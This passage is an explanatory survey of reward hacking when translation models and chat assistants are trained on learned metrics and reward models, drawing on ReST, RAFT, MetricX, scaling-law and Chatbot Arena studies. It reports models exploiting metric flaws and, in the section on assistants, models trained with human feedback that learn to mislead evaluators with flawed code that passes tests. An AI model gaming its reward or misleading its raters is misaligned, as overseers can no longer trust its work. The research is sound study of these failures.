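A model's score can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement in its translations. This is harder to notice than a hotel review in place of a translation, because the translations are still reasonable. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a case at Google DeepMind where the reward was a reference-free version of MetricX.

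ReST starts from a model with ordinary training and alternates two steps:

1. **Grow.** The model writes many translations of each source in the training set, 100 each for the German–English data, and MetricX scores them all. The original human translations stay in the collection.
2. **Improve.** The program discards everything that scores below a threshold and trains the model on the rest, usually in the ordinary way, as if people had written it. It then raises the threshold and repeats the step on the same collection. The last threshold was as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

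After several Improve steps, the model can generate a new collection of translations in another Grow step. The threshold also applies to the human translations, so any that MetricX wrongly scores below it are removed from the training data.

The rewards for German–English, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
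| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

Most of the gain came from filtering, since training on the unfiltered collection added only one point. The second Grow step added 5.3 points here and 0.8 on a set of English–Chinese web texts. Gulcehre and colleagues also combined ReST with best-of-n. With 200 candidates per source, a model trained with three Improve steps reached the highest possible reward, above that of the human references. The translations are unlikely to have been perfect, so MetricX scores could probably no longer separate better translations from worse ones.

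Raters then saw a source with two translations, one from the model with ordinary training and one from a ReST model, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than ordinary training, but the variants with the highest MetricX scores did not gain the most with raters. Raters favoured models trained with a single Grow step, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. A variant trained with B-VMPO also did well with raters, although its reward was lower than that of plain filtering and retraining. B-VMPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour.

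Gulcehre and colleagues think that MetricX became less reliable as the model's outputs moved away from the original model's. They found that the rewards varied widely among translations that raters had scored 3 or below, possibly because MetricX had learned mostly from ratings of good translations. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised the reward, whether the translation was good or bad.

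This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The rewards of bad translations varied widely for the original model too, so MetricX was already unreliable on them before ReST began. Filtering would then inflate the reward as best-of-n does, which alone could make the reward rise faster than quality. But this doesn't easily explain why another Grow step did worse with raters, because selecting on a score with random errors should still improve quality a little. Either MetricX got worse on the new outputs, as Gulcehre and colleagues suggest, or the differences between the variants were partly due to noise in the ratings.

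A direct test would collect human ratings of the newest outputs, refit MetricX to them, and check whether a second Grow step then helps. Gulcehre and colleagues recommend this kind of refitting but left it for later work. Their detailed comparison of rewards with human scores covers only a model with one Grow step, so it can't show how MetricX behaved after two.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compared ReST with PPO, a common method of online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new outputs throughout training and the metric scores them as they appear. With MetricX as the reward, PPO raised the average score only from 70.9 to 71.6, while BLEU on the validation texts fell by nearly 8 points. BLEU did not change under ReST. The researchers regard the fall under PPO as a possible sign of reward hacking. They add that when they used BLEU or BLEURT as the reward, PPO quickly learned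 to exploit the metric's flaws and the translations got worse.

No raters scored the PPO model, and Shu and colleagues' Japanese results show that BLEU can fall by 8 points without much effect on raters' judgements. Still, PPO's reward rose by less than one point as its BLEU fell. The methods plausibly differ because, within one Grow step, ReST learns only from a fixed collection, most of it written by the earlier model, so the model's new outputs can't add more examples of a flaw that was rare there. Online training gives the model a new chance to exploit the metric at every update, and ReST gets another with each new Grow step.

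### How a rare error takes over

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed this feedback in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. Their method, RAFT, resembles a version of ReST that generates new translations after every round. In each round, the model produces eight candidates for each source and trains on the one that a reference-free metric scores highest.

In one Chinese-to-English example, the source is a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky. The reward was COMET-QE-DA, a reference-free metric. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

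Such outputs were rare at first, and a simple calculation shows why that is little comfort. Suppose that a flawed kind of translation makes up 0.1% of a model's outputs, that the metric always scores it highest, and that after each round the model produces each kind of output as often as it won. With eight candidates per source, the flawed share p becomes

1 − (1 − p)⁸

after one round. It grows from 0.1% to 0.8%, then 6%, then 40%, then 98%. A developer who read 300 outputs after the first round would find two or three bad ones and might well think nothing of it. Real models don't copy the winners so exactly, but He and colleagues observed the same pattern. Outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language stayed uncommon through much of the training and could then surge.

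When COMET-QE-DA was the reward, the reward rose but BLEURT fell in three of four settings. The worst case was NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, on language pairs with less training data. Each cell gives the COMET score, then the BLEURT score. Both metrics used reference translations, and neither was the reward.

| Language pair | Before | Trained on the metric | With an error detector |
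|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 / 70.2 | 85.2 / 72.5 | 84.5 / 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 / 62.7 | 64.7 / 33.2 | 77.7 / 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 / 61.5 | 70.5 / 29.7 | 83.1 / 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 / 43.4 | 73.8 / 30.1 | 72.0 / 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 / 59.4 | 73.6 / 41.4 | 79.3 / 65.9 |

On average, COMET scores improved slightly while BLEURT scores fell by 18 points. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. Judged by COMET alone, the Czech–Ukrainian results would have looked like an enormous success. COMET is closely related to the metric used in the reward and probably fails to detect the same errors.

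The simple error detector in the last column sets a translation's reward to minus infinity if the translation is much too long or too short for its source, or if a language-identification program finds the wrong language. That translation can then never be the winner. Adding the detector turned an average loss of 18 BLEURT points into a gain of 6.6 (before rounding).

The same reward on the same language pairs did no harm to another model, LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model that the team had first trained to translate. Its BLEURT score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without any detector. Whether a flaw in the metric matters therefore depends partly on how often the model produces outputs that exploit it.

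Professional translators compared the detector-trained LLaMA-2 model with its starting point and rated its translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. Because these percentages include ties, they are stronger evidence that training did no harm than that it improved the translations. The translators didn't rate the model trained without the detector. The detector made little difference to the automatic scores on these two language pairs, so the human ratings support training on a metric in a setting where over-optimisation was mild.

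### Fluent output in the wrong language

Newer metrics did not close these gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 as the reward for translation among about 100 languages, many of which have few human translations to learn from. It ran the metric without reference translations, so training needed only source texts.

They collected bad outputs that scored well. When the model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on MetricX, where 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst, and 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET. An English paraphrase of the source scored −3.08 on MetricX, and a Chinese version with an invented clause scored −2.05. Each of these MetricX penalties is smaller than the 5-point MQM penalty for one major error. For another sentence, an English paraphrase scored −0.66 on MetricX, while an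 attempt in the right language, Chinese, scored −3.70 because it was padded and partly invented.

Liu and colleagues report that training amplifies these weaknesses until the model merely repeats the source in some language directions. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, instead wrote every translation twice. Because MetricX-24 receives all its texts joined together, the second copy apparently passed for a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The larger models in the study didn't do this.

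The repair has two parts. A language-identification program checks the output, and anything in the wrong language gets −25. For everything else,

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score.

The word-alignment score measures whether the source and the translation cover the same content. A multilingual model represents each word as a vector, and the program pairs words whose vectors are similar in both directions. With k pairs, m words in the source and n in the translation, the precision is k/n, the recall is k/m, and the score combines them:

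F1 = 2k / (m + n).

The German bakery notice has 12 words. If a faithful translation also has 12 words and ten of them pair with words in the notice, F1 is 20/24, or 0.83, which adds 16.7 to the reward. If another translation adds 12 words of invented detail, F1 drops to 20/36, or 0.56, which adds only 11.1. The padded translation would get the higher reward only if MetricX scored it more than 5.6 points better than the faithful one. Words copied from the source would match it perfectly, so the program first masks any passages in the wrong language.

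Liu and colleagues tested each part on LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word fragments, which makes it usable for many languages. Outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible xCOMET score. The last two columns cover translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili.

| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
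|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full repair | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Reference translations | 0.0% | 62 | – | – |

With MetricX as the only reward, the model was almost useless for translation. Adding a language check fixed the most visible problem, but the outputs were still too long and spBLEU ended up below its starting value. xCOMET did not detect the excess length and scored this version slightly higher than the full repair, which added word alignment, so a developer who relied on xCOMET would have kept the padded translations.

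Word alignment is another proxy for quality, and training can over-optimise it. spBLEU on the validation texts rose from 12.9 to 19.7 as the weight on alignment increased from 0 to 20, then fell to 16.7 at a weight of 25. A strong alignment term favours word-for-word translation, so it would presumably suit a technical manual better than a novel.

The full repair raised the average score across 1,414 language directions from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100, according to Gemini 3 Flash, a prompted judge that wasn't part of the reward. Native speakers compared the repaired model with its starting point in two of those directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model 42% of the time and the starting model 24%, with 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the repaired model 51% of the time and the starting model 10%, with 39% ties. This is the clearest human preference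 in any of these experiments, but it covers only two language directions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of MetricX from that of the added terms.

### When training helped and when it harmed

Training on a metric seems to work best when a model can already produce good translations but doesn't do so reliably. In experiments by He and colleagues, larger models gained more, and a model without general pretraining gained nothing. For the language pairs with less data, training LLaMA-2 with a metric on 10,000 untranslated sentences improved it more than additional training on up to 3 million sentence pairs from the web, perhaps because many of those pairs were bad. Liu and colleagues chose to train on language directions in which their model translated neither very badly nor already well.

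Google's English–French system probably had less room to improve. The team had tuned how the system searched for its output, and both versions shown to the raters combined eight models, which by itself raised BLEU by more than a point. They note that the search tuning and the BLEU reward partly fixed the same problems, so the reward would have helped a less polished system more.

A modest amount of training may also capture most of the real improvement. In a simpler method, Liu and colleagues had the starting model write 32 translations of each sentence, used their repaired reward to select the best, and trained the model once on the selected translations. This achieved 70% of the spBLEU gain from full reinforcement learning, but only 36% of the xCOMET gain. The additional training in full reinforcement learning may have mostly raised scores on metrics similar to the reward, or xCOMET may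 have detected improvements that spBLEU missed. The first explanation is somewhat more likely because ReST had its best human evaluation results after a single Grow step.

Training on a metric's score did harm when the model could easily produce output that the metric greatly overrated, such as a hotel review, a text in the wrong language or a copy of the source. The harm tended to appear late in training, after everything had seemed fine. Mixing in ordinary training, combining metrics with different weaknesses and rejecting obvious errors all reduced it.

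The human ratings probably make training on a metric look safer than it is, because developers sent raters only the models they thought worth testing. Five of these six studies used raters, and none of the five found that training clearly made translations worse. But no rater scored the hotel reviews, the PPO model whose BLEU score collapsed, or the models that He et al. and Liu et al. trained without their repairs. The evidence that training can do serious harm comes from automatic scores and plainly wrong outputs.

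Less obvious errors could spread the same way unnoticed. He et al. acknowledge that their detector can't find hallucinations (fluent content with no basis in the source) if the translation has the right length and language. A translation that changed 1970 to 1980 would also pass the length and language tests, and a word-alignment program might well pair the two years because their vectors are so similar.

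## Whether the lesson carries over to reward models for language models

Once developers train a translation system on a metric, a higher score on that metric is weak evidence of better translations. Developers of chatbots and other assistants also train on learned scores, using reward models fitted to human preferences. The argument that the same warning applies to them has four premises:

1. A reward model is the same kind of object as a learned metric.
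2. A reward model can agree with people on ordinary outputs and still be badly wrong about the outputs that optimisation finds.
3. Optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.
4. Reward models for language models are no better protected against this than translation metrics are.

If all four premises are true, a rise in reward alone is not evidence that people prefer the new outputs. The last premise is the hardest to judge because training an assistant is safer than training a translator in some ways and riskier in others.

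### Two names for one kind of scorer

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers working on reward models and those working on evaluation metrics are building the same thing but hardly read each other's work. Gehrmann counted citations in up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations went to the other field, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. Gehrmann classified cited papers crudely, by words such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract. Many papers mention a metric in passing, so the true share of cross-citations may be even lower.

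This separation has a drawback. RewardBench-M, a multilingual test for reward models, includes a task where the model has to pick the translation that people rated higher. The RewardBench-M paper concluded that the harder pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but it didn't test a translation metric. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, on those pairs. The table shows the percentage that each scorer got right, where guessing would get 50%.

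| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese and about as well as the much larger Aya on translations into German. On translations into English it was only a little better than guessing. So an old metric can do a reward model's job on some material, but these results don't show that it is safe to use as a reward.

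Reward models mostly learn from choices between two responses, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of 1 between the rewards of two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 3 doesn't mean that a response is good. A MetricX-24 score of 3, by contrast, predicts a little more than half the penalty for a major error. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to publish a text, but not when a program only compares responses to the same prompt.

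Gehrmann concedes that metrics and reward models differ in larger ways. A metric usually has a narrow task and criteria that several organisations share, whereas a reward model for an assistant has to score many kinds of task. It also has to judge whether the assistant was right to refuse a request, which depends on the developer's own policies. A public benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model suits a particular company. Gehrmann also advises against merging the two fields, because researchers need measures that nobody has trained on. These differences concern what people want the scorer to judge. The scorer is still a network fitted to human judgements, and it can learn the wrong pattern in the same ways.

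### How an accurate reward model can pick a bad response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs but fails under optimisation. An assistant has three possible responses to a prompt. The reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Response | How often the assistant writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
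|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward correlates at 0.88 with quality on the assistant's ordinary outputs. When two randomly drawn responses differ, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time. But it gives its highest score to C, the worst of the three responses. With best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single response to 0.84 for the highest-scoring of four, then falls to 0.76 for the highest-scoring of 16 and 0.47 for the highest-scoring of 100. A rare, overrated flaw produced the same pattern among the invented translations.

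The training data for real reward models also leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and fitted each version to the same human preferences five times, which gave 25 reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts, those of the largest size agreed with held-out human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two of them from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different candidates, out of 16, more than half the time. This may be harmless, since several summaries can be equally good. More worryingly, the reward models' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

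Developers would like a quick test that predicts how a reward model will perform in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, as measured by tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. Accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore predicts quite well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection.

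Benchmark scores were a much rougher guide to PPO training, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the top-scoring models hardly improved the policy, because their developers had built them from a different branch of the model family than the policy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They didn't have people rate the trained policies.

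*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine reward models by training a language model with each and having people judge the results. The team generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model. For each prompt, they used each reward model to pick its top-ranked response and a lower-ranked one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's picks with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the favoured response more likely and the other less likely. Finally, they put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes.

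| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
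| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Five reward models improved on the original, although the interval for ArmoRM overlaps with Llama's. The other four made no clear difference. The largest lead, 38 points, means users would choose the trained model over the original about 55% of the time. For comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times as large, scored only 1228.

The measures that best predicted these votes fit what translation researchers have found about systems and segments. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with individual human choices. How well it ranked 20 whole language models had almost no correlation with the votes, and scores on the original RewardBench, which the developers of all nine reward models could have tuned for, had a negative correlation. Frick and colleagues predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.80, by giving most weight to the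 categories of prompt where a reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but with only nine reward models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Finding out how far optimisation can go before it does harm requires measuring quality at many points along the way, which would be very expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's outputs with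 the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y)),

where P₀(y) is the probability that the original policy writes the output y, and P(y) is the probability after optimisation. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The team used its square root,

d = √KL,

and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the original policy's average:

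best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 candidates.

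| Candidates | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 candidates give 90% of the possible gain. After the peak, the gold score falls slowly. In the real experiments, the proxy's score kept rising past that point, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who sees only the proxy's score can't tell which side of the peak the policy is on.

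Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other. Random errors alone would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so its decline is evidence that the proxies got worse on the outputs that optimisation produced.

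One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. With 100, it ranked a remark about tornadoes highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a confused one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model, which stands in for human judges, thus has flaws of its own. Because the proxies were trained on its labels, they may share some of those flaws, and the curves can't show the damage that shared flaws would do.

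*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, even though these can learn directly from human choices without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences stood in for true quality in that study. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies trained with these methods can start to over-optimise before training has gone through the data once.

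More human comparisons allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once KL exceeds the term that depends on the data, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, and the policy risks over-optimising.

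Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold score depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The score followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). A formula with log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. They have not yet tested their law with human preferences.

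There is some human evidence for the very start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive an approximation for small amounts of optimisation:

gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL.

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A, the initial slope, equals √2 times the correlation between the score and human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. B depends on the quality of outputs with unusually high or low scores, so two scorers with the same correlation can have quite different values of B.

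Choi and colleagues tested this on data that included WMT's MQM ratings, using one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the truth. Forecasts that included B were more accurate than forecasts based on A alone, even though the "metric" was a trained person. The method covers only gentle optimisation, up to a KL of 0.10, and picking the better of two candidates already gives a KL of 0.19 by the usual formula. The calculation also shifts weight between translations of different source texts, so some of the gain may come from favouring easy texts. When the team trained a policy with DPO, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gives for the same KL, and it was measured with another reward model rather than by people.

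Fresh human feedback can postpone the decline. Suppose that developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model k times, so that each round covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain from reinforcement learning is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k.

The last term is the benefit of refitting. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. This agrees with the 2026 survey's conclusion that repeated refitting slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

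### Rare errors of enormous size

Developers often try to keep a policy near its starting point by maximising

average reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Whether this works can depend on how large the reward model's rare errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially.

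Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in 200 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 5, but people see no improvement. The penalty is small because the policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.04. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence would raise the average error by less than 0.3.

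Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy while being no better than it. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty instead makes true quality grow without bound. They tested two open reward models, one of which, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a language model, which suggests light tails. A search for text that Starling would greatly overrate found only extremely improbable strings with modest scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

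This is reassuring about one kind of disaster, but the proof requires more than light tails. The errors must also be independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition, and MetricX-24 shows why that matters. Its limited scale rules out enormous errors, but it overrated some of the worst outputs, so training on it produced a model that mostly wrote in the wrong language.

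### Several reward models at once

Combining metrics with different weaknesses helped in translation, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested the same idea on their reward models. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model chose outputs that beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model fitted to the same preferences, which may have inflated all three figures. Ensembles also beat single reward models when a prompted language model was the judge. Its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

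The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its responses written as lists to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them short and removed their numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong.

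*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this limit. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that the members' average reward would produce, and that average includes any bias the members share.

Prompted judges may have the same problem. In another of Gehrmann's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judged whether summaries were faithful to their articles. The two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters. A metric fitted to human ratings predicted those ratings better than either model did. The high agreement between models from competing companies suggests that they rely on similar features of the text, so a second judge may catch fewer of the first one's errors than a developer hopes.

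### Where assistants are safer and where they aren't

In translation, the source text determines most of what a good output should contain. If a translation adds a clause, a program can look for a counterpart in the source. A request such as "help me write to my landlord" has thousands of good answers, so it's much harder to say which sentences don't belong. Translation also has agreed categories of error and specialists who know how to apply them. People who rate assistants may disagree about how long or blunt an answer should be, or whether the assistant should have answered at all.

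Optimisation can turn a mild disagreement among raters into a uniform style. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones that are otherwise just as good. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the long answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Best-of-n then picks the long answer every time, so the 40% never get the short answers they prefer, even though the reward model hasn't made an error in the usual sense. The choice between literal and free translation raises a milder version of this problem, because a publisher can at least state which it wants.

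Raters can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after ordinary training on human feedback, with a reward that was not designed to make the model mislead them. On programming tasks, the trained models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their code was less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Human approval can therefore rise along with the reward while the work gets no better. Translation raters also miss errors, and some WMT raters missed most of them. But a bilingual expert with the source text and enough time can usually find them, whereas checking a long program or a scientific argument may take longer than writing it.

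A program can check some of an assistant's tasks, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running a piece of code. No such check exists for a whole translation. Training on checkable tasks needs no learned reward, and a confident tone doesn't raise the reward. Learned rewards are a poor substitute where a check is possible. On a set of questions with known answers that Frick and colleagues assembled, the best reward model picked the correct response over an incorrect one only 69% of the time. Checks have gaps too, as the misleading programs show, and they don't cover advice, conversation or most writing.

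Developers are also making the evaluation of open-ended tasks more like that of translation. Gehrmann describes a move towards rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that a judge applies one by one, much as an MQM specialist looks for particular kinds of error. This makes an irrelevant feature less likely to raise the score, provided that the rubric covers what matters.

Some reward models for assistants are far larger than any translation metric, but larger reward models haven't consistently performed better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies resisted optimisation better. But in the Chatbot Arena test, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave the lowest-scoring policy, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the scores a reward model gave its own choices and the scores other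 reward models gave them didn't disappear with scale.

The fourth premise is therefore false for tasks with a thorough check and probably true for the rest. Assistants have, if anything, less protection than translation systems on open-ended requests, because the criteria are vaguer and the raters are easier to mislead.

### What moderate optimisation achieves

The same experiments are also good evidence that learned rewards can be useful even when the scorers have known flaws. Users clearly preferred four of the nine policies in the Chatbot Arena test to the original, and none was clearly worse. With a suitable reward model, PPO raised the average test score of Malik and colleagues' policy from 54.1 to around 60. In translation, raters preferred the output of every ReST variant to that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

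In theory, if the score correlates positively with quality among the policy's own outputs, the first small steps of optimisation improve quality on average. Quality may decline later, and the timing of any decline depends on which outputs the scorer overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which quality under a flawed reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

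One fair objection is that developers rarely optimise far enough to reach the decline. In the Chatbot Arena test, DPO used 16 responses per prompt from the original model and no new ones during training, which is closer to a single round of ReST than to the long runs in which translation models collapsed. When optimisation is moderate and the reward model has worked before on similar prompts, it is reasonable to expect some improvement from a rise in reward. But this expectation depends on the earlier comparison with human ratings, because the reward also rises when a policy gets worse.

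Even moderate optimisation can fail to help. For each of the nine reward models, DPO trained a policy to write more like the responses that the model scored highly. A developer who looked only at the rewards would probably have counted nine successes, but users clearly confirmed only four of them.

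## Combining automatic scores with human ratings

Frick and colleagues needed 12,190 votes to find out which of their nine trained policies users preferred. Few developers can collect that many after every change to a model, but they can have people rate a small random sample of the outputs. Those ratings show how far off the average automatic score is, so developers can correct it.

### Correcting the automatic average

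A developer runs a metric on 10,000 translated segments and gets an average of 84 out of 100. Raters then score 200 of these segments, picked at random, on the same scale. On those 200, they average 6 points less than the metric does. The corrected estimate is

84 − 6 = 78.

In general,

estimate = average metric score on all segments + average of (human score − metric score) on the rated segments.

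Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 ratings. If the gap between raters and metric has a standard deviation of 15 points across segments, the average gap has a standard error of 15/√200, or about 1.06. The metric's average over 10,000 segments adds almost no further uncertainty, so the 95% interval runs from about 75.9 to 80.1. If human scores have a standard deviation of 20, the average of the 200 ratings alone would have a standard error of 1.41. Matching the combined estimate would take about 350 human ratings, so using the metric saves about 150.

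Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works even if the metric has a large bias, because a metric that scored everything 30 points higher would simply get a correction 30 points larger. The metric does need to rise and fall with the human scores from segment to segment. If the two are unrelated, the gap varies more than the human scores do, and the correction makes the estimate less precise. The usual remedy is a weight λ:

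estimate = λ × average metric score on the unrated segments + average of (human score − λ × metric score) on the rated ones.

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the metric, and with λ = 1 it is the simple correction. When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the best λ is the covariance of the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. With that weight, L ratings are worth as much as

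L / (1 − r²)

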